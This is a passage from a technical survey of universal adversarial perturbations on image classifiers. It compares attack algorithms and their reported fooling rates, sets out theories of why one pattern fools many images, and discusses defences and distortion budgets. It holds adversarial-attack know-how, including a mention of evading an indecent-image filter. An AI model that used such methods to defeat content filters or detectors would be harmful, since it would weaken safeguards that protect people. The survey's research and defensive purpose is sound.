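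Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a value β. With β = 9, the averages become 3.07 and 4, and the better pattern now scores higher. When an image's true class has a probability below about 1 in 8,100, its loss is above the cap, so its gradient is zero and it no longer affects the update. In their tests on Inception v3, the attack was more effective with this cap than without one.

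This attack reduced accuracy to 22.5% on VGG-16 and 19.8% on GoogLeNet, compared with 36.0% and 40.7% for the original algorithm in the same test. It took 953 seconds on VGG-16 and 482 seconds on GoogLeNet, about 6 and 20 times as fast as the original.

Taking the sign of the gradient isn't essential. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, sign steps reduced accuracy to 13.8% at ε = 8. Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, reduced it to 13.3%, and raw gradients with momentum reduced it to 13.1%. Only raw gradients without momentum were much less effective, leaving accuracy at 42.6%.

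### Two refinements

Sign steps lose information when gradients vary from batch to batch. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, gives an example in which a pixel's gradient entry is 0.70 on one batch and −0.01 on the next. The sum is positive, but the two sign steps cancel. Larger batches would reduce this variation, but Liu, Zhong and colleagues argue that they also lead to narrow peaks of the loss, and that perturbations found there work less well on new images and other networks.

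Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), takes a batch of 250 images and makes a series of trial steps on groups of one, two or ten. It adds up the gradients from these steps, returns to where it started, and takes one sign step along the sum. The trial steps go through the images two or four times per update, so SGA needs more computation than the plain attack. To check whether the extra computation fully explained the gain, Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the endpoint of the trial steps, which takes the same number of gradients but worked markedly worse.

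*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DM-UAP, which deliberately makes the search for a perturbation harder. Before each update to the perturbation, DM-UAP slightly adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the batch, then adjusts the images to lower it further. The perturbation must then raise the loss on the adjusted network and images. The limits on these adjustments start small and grow with each pass. The adjustments are made only during the search, and testing uses the original network and images.

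### Patterns computed without images

*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) can be used when an attacker has a network's weights but none of its training images. It feeds the pattern alone into the network and maximises the product of the layers' average activations. The idea is that a pattern that strongly activates every layer will overwhelm the image's contribution. The attack uses the logarithm of the product, so doubling a small average activation counts as much as doubling a large one.

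At ε = 10, this pattern changed 56.4% of GoogLeNet's labels and between 40% and 50% of labels on four other networks. These rates are well below the original algorithm's 78.9% but well above the effect of random noise, which *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) puts at 8–10%.

GD-UAP, a follow-up from the same group, uses rough information about what images look like. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes how GD-UAP adds the pattern to random images with the same mean and spread as the training data, or to some real images if the attacker has them. The method also repeatedly halves the pattern's magnitude during the search, because the pattern otherwise soon reaches the budget.

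The attacker can also recover substitute images, known as class impressions, from the network itself. The attacker optimises an input until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class, repeats this for other classes, and trains on the resulting images.

### Networks that generate the pattern

A generator is a second neural network that turns random numbers into a pattern. The attacker trains the generator's weights and leaves the target network unchanged. A trained generator can produce a pattern in one pass, and some can produce many different patterns.

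*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) introduced such a generator, called UAN, and tested its transfer on CIFAR-10. Patterns trained against VGG-19 caused a 61.2% error rate on ResNet-101, only 5.4 points less than on VGG-19. NAG, another generator, is trained with an extra loss term that rewards patterns for affecting the same image in different ways, to keep the generator from producing just one pattern.

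*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) introduced GAP, which feeds one fixed noise image to the generator, scales the output to the budget, and adds the result to every training image. For untargeted attacks, the generator is trained either to maximise the logarithm of the cross-entropy or to push images towards their least likely class. The logarithm acts much like the cap, because an image's influence shrinks as its loss grows.

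Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, combine GAP's design with the loss from *Fast Feature Fool*, which they apply only to the first layer. They had found that different networks respond to an image most similarly in that layer, so a pattern that disturbs it should be more likely to transfer. On a similarity index with a maximum of 1, the first layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 scored 0.57 and the sixth layers 0.01. They report an average fooling rate of 93.36% on the networks used to train the generators, compared with 82.16% for GAP.

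### The reported gains

These are white-box fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set at ε = 10. The last column shows how the paper the figures come from treated the original algorithm.

| Attack | Figures from | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% | own result |
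| Original | Liu and colleagues | 74.5% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 79.4% | re-run |
| Original | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 55.0% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 57.4% | re-run |
| Fast Feature Fool | Hashemi and colleagues | – | 47.1% | 43.6% | 29.8% | copied |
| Class impressions | Hashemi and colleagues | – | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% | copied |
| GAP | Poursaeed and colleagues | – | 83.7% | 80.1% | – | copied |
| NAG | Liu and colleagues | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% | copied |
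| Generator with first-layer loss | Hashemi and colleagues | – | 95.7% | 94.0% | 90.4% | copied |
| Averaged sign attack | Liu and colleagues | 90.7% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 90.8% | re-run |
| Averaged sign attack with momentum | Liu and colleagues | 92.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 92.8% | re-run |
| SGA with momentum | Liu and colleagues | 92.1% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% | copied |
| DM-UAP | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 93.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 92.9% | copied |

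Most of the improvement came from the first change, which replaced separate pushes with an averaged gradient. The original algorithm's published fooling rate, averaged over the four networks, is 79.8%. The plain averaged attack reaches 92.0%, adding momentum raises this to 94.7%, and SGA with momentum and DM-UAP both reach 95.6%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call SGA the previous state of the art, but their single-network comparisons with DM-UAP use SGA without momentum. With 10,000 images, DM-UAP has no white-box advantage over the published figures for SGA with momentum.

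Both papers copy the original's rates into their white-box tables but re-run the algorithm for their transfer tables. The choice between copied and re-run rates matters most on GoogLeNet, where DM-UAP leads the original by 14 points with the copied rate and 38 with the re-run one. The re-runs probably understate what the algorithm can do. With 500 images, they changed only about 16% of GoogLeNet's labels, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported more than 30%.

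Sometimes the figure used for the original algorithm determines which attack appears stronger. A pattern that Hashemi and colleagues computed on VGG-16 changed 36.3% of ResNet-152's labels. That is far below the 63.4% they copied for the original algorithm, but above the 29.4% and 31.3% from the two re-runs.

Later papers also copy some figures under the wrong network. GAP's rate of 82.7% was measured on Inception v3, and Poursaeed and colleagues state in a footnote that they compared it with the original's GoogLeNet figure for lack of a better one. Later tables list the 82.7% under GoogLeNet or, in Hashemi and colleagues' table, under ResNet-152, where it is included in the 82.16% average. Hashemi and colleagues' attack still leads GAP by about 13 points on the two VGG networks alone, and re-runs of GAP on ResNet-152 reached only 67.8% and 73.8%. Later papers also list the original's 93.3%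 under AlexNet, which the table above leaves out, but that figure is for CaffeNet, a closely related network.

A high rate can also come from a different perturbation budget. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) reports 98.3% on VGG-16, but its attack slightly warps the image as well as adding a pattern, so an ℓ∞ limit on the pattern doesn't account for the warping.

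### More images

The number of images matters much more for some attacks than for others. From the re-runs by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the average white-box rates on the same four networks are:

| Attack | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.7% | 65.6% |
| Averaged sign attack | 53.2% | 90.5% |
| SGA | 73.7% | 93.9% |
| AT-UAP (adjusts the images but not the weights) | 84.8% | 94.2% |
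| DM-UAP | 91.3% | 95.6% |

DM-UAP does slightly better with 500 images than the plain averaged attack does with 10,000. Its real contribution is to attacks with little data.

The plain attack's weaker results with few images may be partly due to too few updates, not just too little data. The listed settings are 20 passes in batches of 125, which give 1,600 updates with 10,000 images but only 80 with 500. Shafahi and colleagues ran 100 passes when they had 500 images and ten when they had more than 2,000.

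### A better loss

Weng and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss by running six losses in the same program, with 20,000 images, five passes and ε = 10. They did this once with ImageNet images and once with photographs from COCO, a separate collection. The average fooling rates on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 were:

| Loss | ImageNet images | COCO images |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of clean and perturbed logits (minimised) | 96.1% | 95.6% |
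| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Relative cross-entropy (uses the change in the logits) | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Layer activations, as in Fast Feature Fool | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Logit margin | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| Cross-entropy towards the least likely class | 87.9% | 85.4% |

The least likely class was an excellent target in Kurakin and colleagues' single-image attacks, but it ranks last here with ImageNet images. A plausible reason is that the least likely class varies between images, which pulls a shared pattern in different directions.

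The activation loss is surprisingly strong when used with images. It changed 95.8% of VGG-16's labels, about twice the 47.1% that Fast Feature Fool changed without them. The optimisers also differ, but the comparison suggests that Fast Feature Fool is weaker mainly because it lacks images, not because of its loss.

Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of training images barely matters holds for the cosine loss but not for the margin loss, whose results fell almost 11 points when they switched to COCO. They also report rates of up to 99% for generators, which they count as universal because the same generator works on any image. But these generators produce a different perturbation for each input image. Finding one fixed pattern is harder, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

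The evidence for Hashemi and colleagues' first-layer loss is weaker than their average suggests. In a tuning run, adding the loss raised the average fooling rate across four networks from 84.7% to 91.3%, but most of the gain came from VGG-19, which rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. The other three networks gained between 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points. VGG-19's low score without the loss may simply have been a bad run. On VGG-16, their generator reached 92.9% without the loss, compared with 83.7% for GAP, so other details of the training must account for most of the generator's lead over GAP.

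### Several surrogates

A second surrogate model can improve transfer as much as a better algorithm. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG-16 alone and on VGG-16 and AlexNet together, then tested them on GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. With the plain averaged attack, adding AlexNet raised the average fooling rate on these three models from 58.2% to 66.1%. Switching to SGA with VGG-16 alone raised it to 65.2%. SGA with both surrogates reached 68.6%, a smaller gain than the two separate gains added together.

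Poursaeed and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they trained a generator against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together. Under an ℓ2 budget, the fooling rate on ResNet-152 rose only from 52.2% with VGG-16 alone to 54.1%, because the two VGG networks are so similar.

### A longer search

Later attacks also take longer. For a pattern computed on VGG-16, Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured 28 minutes for the plain averaged attack, 73 for AT-UAP, 89 for SGA and 141 for DM-UAP. They consider the extra time negligible because the pattern can be reused. That is reasonable for a real attack, but it doesn't settle whether the later algorithms are better. A comparison with DM-UAP at equal running time would give the plain attack about 100 passes instead of its usual 20, or several attempts from different starting points.

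The control experiment with SGA's trial steps is the best evidence that these gains don't come from computation alone. Momentum adds almost no computation, so it needs no such control. It raised the plain attack's average by 2.7 points, more than SGA added to the attack with momentum.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

DM-UAP's comparison from March 2025 is the most careful of the recent ones, because every attack had the same budget of 10/255 and the baselines included strong recent attacks. Its weak point is that SGA with momentum scored lower in the re-run than in its published result. With AlexNet and VGG-16 as joint surrogates, DM-UAP averaged 76.9% over six networks and SGA with momentum averaged 73.9%, but Liu and colleagues had published 77.1% for SGA with momentum in the same test.

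*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm that needs no gradients. It keeps a population of 50 patterns, favours those that cause the most errors on a batch of 64 images, and combines and randomly alters them. It also penalises patterns above a size limit, which tightens over time. The attack reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% after 64 generations, whereas an earlier evolutionary attack left it at 44.6% after 1,408 generations.

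The paper measures distortion by mean squared error, which was below 50 for the new attack and 394 for the earlier one. The new attack is clearly better than its predecessor, but the paper compares it with no other attack, so the conclusion that it outperforms existing universal attacks in general is too broad. Its distortion budget also can't be converted into an ℓ∞ limit, because changing every value by 7 levels gives an error of 49, while changing one value in fifty by 50 levels gives almost the same error, 50.

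For a rough comparison, at ε = 10 the mean squared error can't exceed 100. When Shafahi and colleagues re-ran the original algorithm under that limit, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as under the evolutionary attack. Their own attack reduced it to 19.8%. Both the original algorithm and their attack had the advantage of using gradients, so a fairer comparison would be with another gradient-free attack, such as the one in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020). That paper compares its attack with the original algorithm, Fast Feature Fool and NAG.

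*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) attacks classifiers that distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. Its universal pattern, which is restricted to a band of the image, caused the detector to classify about 35% of generated images as real. The paper's own per-image attack does better. Comparing the two shows how much effectiveness is lost by using one pattern for every image, but not how the pattern compares with other universal attacks. The averaged sign attack would be an easy baseline to add, since restricting it to the band only requires setting the gradient to zero elsewhere.

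### Which universal baseline to use

For a white-box claim with plenty of images, the right baseline is the averaged sign attack with momentum and a capped loss. It takes a few lines of code, and the two papers that ran the plain version got similar four-network averages, 92.0% and 90.5%, compared with 77.1% and 65.6% for the original algorithm. Any claim to have the strongest attack should also be tested against SGA with momentum. But with 10,000 images and ε = 10, these attacks already exceed 90% on every network in the table, so there is little room to show an improvement. A smaller budget or fewer images would separate them better. With a few hundred images, the right baseline is DM-UAP.

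Papers that claim an attack works without data should state clearly what the attacker lacks. If only the original training images are missing, the baseline should be a pattern computed with the cosine loss on other photographs. In tests by Weng and colleagues, this substitution lowered the score by half a point. If the attacker has no photographs at all, artificial images can replace them. Weng and colleagues describe a method that uses the same loss on randomly generated jigsaw patterns. Fast Feature Fool is too weak to be the only comparison, since class impressions beat it by 24 to 31 points.

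For transfer, the averages below cover all 20 combinations in which a pattern from one of five networks, AlexNet and the four in the main table, meets another of the five:

| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original, re-run | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| Averaged sign attack | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Averaged sign attack with momentum | 58.6% | – |
| SGA | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| SGA with momentum | 63.9% | – |
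| DM-UAP | – | 64.3% |

SGA with momentum is the best choice here. DM-UAP's lead of 0.4 points comes from a different paper and is too small to justify a run about 1.6 times as long as SGA's. The original algorithm is a poor transfer baseline even when its published rates are used. With CaffeNet in place of AlexNet, those rates average 51.2%, which is still below the plain averaged attack's rate.

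A transfer comparison should report the fooling rate on each target. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* instead divides the target's rate by the source's. An attack that fools the source on 40% of images and the target on 36% therefore scores 90%, while one that fools them on 95% and 60% scores 63%, even though it fools the target far more often.

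## Why one perturbation fools many images, and which models resist it

A universal perturbation works on images that weren't used to compute it, whereas random noise of the same size hardly works. Different images must therefore share some weakness. Researchers have looked for it in the boundaries between classes, in the perturbation itself and in the network's early layers.

### Boundaries that face the same way

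If an image has n pixel values and lies a distance r from the nearest class boundary, a random vector needs a length of roughly √n·r to reach that boundary, because almost all of its length runs parallel to it. For most ImageNet images, the required length is about 20,000, ten times the ℓ2 norm allowed for the original universal perturbations. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about that large.

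Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how closely these directions are related. For each of many validation images, they computed the smallest push that changes CaffeNet's label. Such a push meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction indicates which way the boundary faces. They scaled every push to length 1, made the pushes the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, which measure how far the columns spread along perpendicular directions (the singular vectors). The singular values fell quickly, unlike those of a matrix with random columns, so most pushes lie near a space with far fewer dimensions than an image has.

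A random vector of length 2,000, drawn from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, changed nearly 38% of the labels when added to images not used in the analysis. Ordinary random vectors changed 10%, and the universal pattern changed 85%. The shared space therefore explains only part of the universal pattern's effect, and the rest depends on choosing a good direction within that space.

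In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) calculated how much of this vulnerability flat decision boundaries could explain. If the boundaries are flat near each image and the pushes across them lie in a space of m dimensions, the required length of a universal perturbation grows with √m instead of √n, where n is the number of pixel values. For n = 150,528, √n is 388, while √m is only 10 if m is 100. But the theorem guarantees only that either a pattern or its negative fools most images. If one flat boundary separates two equally common classes, a fixed pattern can fool at most half of the images, since it moves the other half further from the boundary. In deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the guaranteed pattern is then too large to explain how vulnerable these networks are.

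Their fuller explanation is the curvature of the decision boundary. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 1 unit to the right of an image. If the boundary is a flat vertical wall, moving straight up never reaches it. If it is a circle of radius 5 centred 4 units to the left of the image, moving 3 units up or down reaches it, because 3² + 4² = 5². They prove that if the boundaries around most images curve this way along a shared set of directions, a small universal perturbation exists, and that stronger curvature allows a smaller one. They also report finding such directions in leading networks.

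*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* argues that boundaries are largely flat. On a small MNIST network, a plane fitted 38 of 81 boundaries between pairs of classes very closely. Both findings can be true, since a boundary may be nearly flat in most directions and curve in a few.

### A few labels absorb most images

The labels that images receive under the perturbation are unevenly distributed. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images receive. The arrows form separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster point to a single label. The algorithm isn't designed to favor these dominant labels. The researchers suggest that they occupy large regions of the space of images, which makes them easy to reach from many starting images.

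Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, connect dominant labels to neural collapse. Late in training, images of the same class produce nearly identical values in the layer just before the logits, so a pattern that moves one of them across a boundary at that layer will probably move the others too. Their attack makes the values in this layer as different as possible from those of the clean image, and they found that the perturbed images gather around a new common direction. A pattern built from only 32 images changed 97.2% of VGG-16's labels. Neural collapse better explains why a pattern works on all images of one class than why it works across classes.

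Dominant labels also limit how far a universal attack can lower accuracy. If a perturbation made the network label every CIFAR-10 image "frog", the network would still be correct on the 10% of images that show frogs.

### The pattern as a feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, propose that the perturbation influences the classifier's output more than the image does. They ran an image, a perturbation and their sum through VGG-19 separately and compared the three lists of logits using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. They first tried the method on pairs of photographs added together. In the 445 pairs where the sum received the label of one of the photographs, that photograph's logits had the higher correlation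 with the sum's logits 96% of the time.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 levels, well above the usual universal budget of 10, barely changed the image's logits, which had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean image. Adding a universal pattern aimed at the class "sea lion" brought that correlation close to zero, and the perturbed image's logits followed those of the pattern alone. An untargeted universal pattern also outweighed the image, though less strongly. With a PGD perturbation made for one image, the perturbed image's logits still mostly followed those of the clean image, but the label was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation is a feature in its own right and that images act as noise on top of it. Their main analysis uses one photograph throughout, so the exact correlations matter less than the contrast between the two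 kinds of perturbation.

If this account is right, an attacker should be able to compute the pattern on almost any photographs, since they serve only as background. Zhang and colleagues did so for targeted patterns, with results comparable to those from the original training images. Weng and colleagues saw only a small loss when they replaced ImageNet images with COCO photographs, which is also consistent with the account.

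However, a pattern can dominate one network while containing little that helps to recognise the class. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using a ten-class version of ImageNet. They added to each training image a perturbation aimed at a random class, relabelled the image as that class, and trained a new network on the result. Because the classes were chosen at random, the perturbations were the only useful clue to the labels. On clean, correctly labelled test images, the new network reached 74.5% accuracy if the perturbations were specific to each image and 23.2% if they were universal. Accuracy was 34.3% when 16 images had to share a pattern and 19.1% when 256 did.

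Universal perturbations look more like their target class to people than single-image perturbations do, with visible dog heads and birds. They also kept some of their effect when shifted by more than eight pixels, whereas single-image perturbations dropped to chance level.

### Disturbing the early layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets search for the small perturbation that most changes the output of a layer inside the network, summed over a batch of images. For each image, this change is approximately the layer's Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels) times the perturbation. The resulting patterns are full of edges and resemble pictures that strongly activate the edge detectors in GoogLeNet's first layer. They argue that networks of every design learn to detect edges first, so a pattern of false edges disrupts them all.

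Patterns from early layers tended to fool more images than patterns from late ones, but a larger disturbance within a network did not reliably mean a higher fooling rate. One VGG-19 layer with a maximum disturbance of 785 gave a rate of 60%, while a later layer with 3,064 gave 52%. The size of the change in a layer's output evidently matters less than whether the change persists through later layers.

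### What would separate the explanations

These accounts largely overlap, because in all of them the network responds to the pattern in much the same way whatever the underlying image. A strong feature would push many images in the same direction, and shared boundary directions are a geometric description of the same effect.

Subtracting the pattern instead of adding it would be an easy way to distinguish some of these explanations. In the circle example, moving up and moving down work equally well, and a small perturbation and its negative disturb an early layer by about the same amount. If the pattern works because it resembles a sea lion, its negative has no obvious reason to work. If the boundaries are flat, subtracting the pattern would move most images away from the boundary they crossed when it was added.

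The network's confidence in the new label is another clue, because a dominant feature should produce high confidence, whereas false edges might leave it low. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that targeted universal patterns sharply lower the entropy in a network's layers, a sign of greater certainty. By contrast, Khrulkov and Oseledets found that their patterns usually gave the winning class a low probability, and in one image they followed closely, it was barely ahead of the second most likely class. The two groups used different kinds of patterns, so universal perturbations may not all work the same way.

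### A universal attack cannot beat the best single-image attack

A universal perturbation cannot fool a larger share of test images than a perfect single-image attack with the same budget. Let A be the success rate of the perfect single-image attack, which is the share of test images that at least one perturbation within the budget causes the model to mislabel. Any universal perturbation v within the budget is an allowed perturbation of every image, so each image that v fools counts towards A.

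The proof works for any norm, and for fooling rates as well as wrong labels, provided both attacks use the same budget, measure and rule for clipping pixels. The inequality can be strict. In the earlier two-pixel example, each of the three images has a perturbation within ε = 0.5 that changes its label, but no single perturbation of that size changes more than two of the labels.

A perfect single-image attack is at least as effective as any universal perturbation of the same size, but a real one can do worse. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8, Shafahi and colleagues measured 9.2% accuracy under a universal perturbation and 13.3% under FGSM. On a network trained against FGSM, accuracy was 51.0% under the universal perturbation and 95.2% under FGSM. When a universal perturbation lowers accuracy more than a single-image attack does, the single-image attack must have missed adversarial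 examples, so universal perturbations can be used as another check for gradient masking.

### The gap on the same networks

Shafahi and colleagues attacked several versions of a CIFAR-10 network with both a universal perturbation and 20 steps of PGD, at ε = 8:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
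| Against FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Against universal perturbations, sign updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Against universal perturbations, Adam updates | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |

The PGD-trained network loses about one percentage point of accuracy to the universal attack and 41 to PGD, so surviving a universal attack is weak evidence of robustness. This is even clearer in the last two rows, where the networks are almost equally accurate under the universal attack but 17.2% and 2.6% accurate under PGD. Ranking the networks by accuracy under the universal attack would also put both of them above the PGD-trained network, which is by far the most robust of the five to PGD.

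Failing a universal attack is much stronger evidence. The undefended network's 9.2% accuracy is close to the 10% that would remain if the pattern sent every image to one class, so the universal attack was probably near its limit on this network.

The inequality guarantees that a PGD-trained network resists universal perturbations at least as well as it resists single-image attacks, but it doesn't explain why the network resists them so much better. An adversarially trained network still has adversarial examples, but an experiment in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* suggests that their perturbations point in different directions for different images. On an ordinary MNIST network, a random vector from the span of the first five singular vectors of FGSM perturbations fooled 36% of images. On an adversarially trained network, the same procedure fooled 1.7%,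 and the singular values fell more slowly.

### Training against universal perturbations

Fine-tuning VGG-F on a fixed set of ten universal patterns, the obvious defence, lowered the fooling rate of a new pattern only from 93.7% to 76.2%. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten new patterns computed for the fine-tuned network, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

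In universal adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues instead keep updating one perturbation throughout training. After each batch, the method updates the network's weights to lower the loss, then updates the perturbation to raise the loss, with a step of ε times the sign of the average gradient. This takes twice as long as ordinary training, while PGD training takes about eight times as long. A faster version gets both updates from the same backward pass and adds almost no time to ordinary training.

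On ImageNet at ε = 10, these methods gave the following results for AlexNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Cheaper version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On a larger network, ResNet-101, universal adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%. Shafahi and colleagues note that no ImageNet network at the time could resist single-image attacks with a budget this large, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness in general.

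Training with a single perturbation still protects some classes better than others. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) therefore uses a separate perturbation for each class. An attacker normally couldn't use these as intended without knowing an image's true class, but their variety makes them better for training. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that this greatly improves robustness to universal attacks.

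### Transformers and pretrained networks

Vision transformers resist universal perturbations somewhat better than convolutional networks of similar size, and they are much harder to fool with patterns from other networks. Ye and colleagues attacked three sizes of DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, at ε = 10/255. These are the fooling rates:

| Network attacked | Pattern computed on that network | Best pattern from another convolutional network | Best pattern from another DeiT |
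|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 84.6% | 37.4% |
| DeiT-Ti (smallest) | 92.5% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 22.0% | 32.8% |
| DeiT-B (largest) | 85.6% | 15.1% | 21.4% |

Universal perturbations made for convolutional networks transfer poorly to the transformer DeiT-B. They fool it on at most about 15% of images, not far above the rate for random noise, while a perturbation computed on DeiT-B itself fools it on 85.6%. Transformers also seemed more resistant partly because earlier attacks were weaker; one earlier universal attack changed DeiT-B's label on only 69.3% of images.

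*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) warns that many early claims about robust transformers compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. In a recent result, the evolutionary attack by Wang and colleagues reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a transformer, and from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The same objection applies here, because ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

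The way a network learns can matter more than its architecture. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested networks pretrained without labels against a range of universal attacks. With DINO pretraining, a ResNet lost 44% of its clean accuracy on average, while a large transformer lost 38%. With MoCoV3 pretraining, the ResNet lost 36% and a transformer of similar size lost 64%. Some of the attacks were designed for convolutional networks, which may make the transformers look more robust than they are, but that would not explain the MoCoV3 transformer's poor result.

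Many users fine-tune a pretrained network, which means training it further on their own images. Çağatan and colleagues compared how much accuracy eight ResNets lost under attack on ImageNet and after fine-tuning on other datasets. The rank correlation was 0.88 for universal attacks, so the networks that were most vulnerable before fine-tuning mostly remained so, but only 0.12 for single-image attacks. Testing the original network with a universal attack is therefore a much better guide to the vulnerability of its fine-tuned versions than testing it with a single-image attack. The transformers in these studies have fewer than about 100 million parameters, and the results may not apply to much larger ones.

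### When a universal attack is the right test

Some attackers have to choose the perturbation before they know the image. They may lack the time or computing power to attack each image as it arrives, or they may want to disguise an object that someone will select later. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* gives the example of a filter for indecent images. An attacker could add the same pattern to every upload to keep the filter from recognising indecent images.

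PGD results understate a network's robustness to an attacker limited to universal perturbations. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 45.8% under PGD but 86.1% under the universal attack. The network trained against universal perturbations is the better choice for this threat because it has an accuracy of 91.8% under the same attack, has higher clean accuracy, and takes less time to train.

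The test still needs a new pattern computed on the finished network, and the attacker must be limited to one pattern. An attacker who can pick the best of several prepared patterns for each image will do at least as well as with any one of them, and accuracy under a single pattern then overstates the network's protection.

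## What a fixed distortion budget holds equal

Researchers normally compare attacks, or networks, at the same ℓ∞ budget ε. An equal ε ensures only that no perturbation changes any pixel value by more than ε. The number of values that change, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and its visibility can still differ.

### Where the customary budgets come from

Most published tests use one of four ℓ∞ budgets: 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 for robust ImageNet networks, 16/255 for transfer attacks on ImageNet, and 10/255 for universal perturbations.

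The budget of 16 probably comes from Google Brain's contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). According to the rules summarised in *CAAD 2018* (2018), the organisers picked a whole number of levels from 4 to 16 at test time, a range meant to keep the changes imperceptible. Later tests used only the top of the range, which *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) calls the competition's distortion bound. This dropped the part of the task that required attacks to handle different budgets. Dong and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, used two surrogates for targeted attacks at budgets below 8 and five at larger ones.

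Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the perturbation to 10 levels in the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm because both are far below the norms of an average ImageNet image, about 250 and 50,000. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) instead compares its universal attack with others at 16/255, or 16 levels.

The CIFAR-10 figure is the budget Mądry's group trained its network for. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes a perturbation of 8 levels as common and hardly visible. The usual budget on ImageNet has fallen. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, lists three early defences built for 16/255, four times today's usual budget.

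Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no stated reasons for the customary values of ε. Visibility is a reason to keep ε small, but it doesn't explain why 8 is better than 6. The images do set an upper limit. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, the midpoint lies within D/2 of both, so no classifier can be robust on both at ε = D/2. On a scale from 0 to 1, Risse and colleagues measured the smallest such distance as 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs, which puts the limits at about 34 and 9 levels. A budget of 16 would therefore be reasonable on CIFAR-10, but no classifier could be robust at that budget on the closest pair of traffic sign images with different labels.

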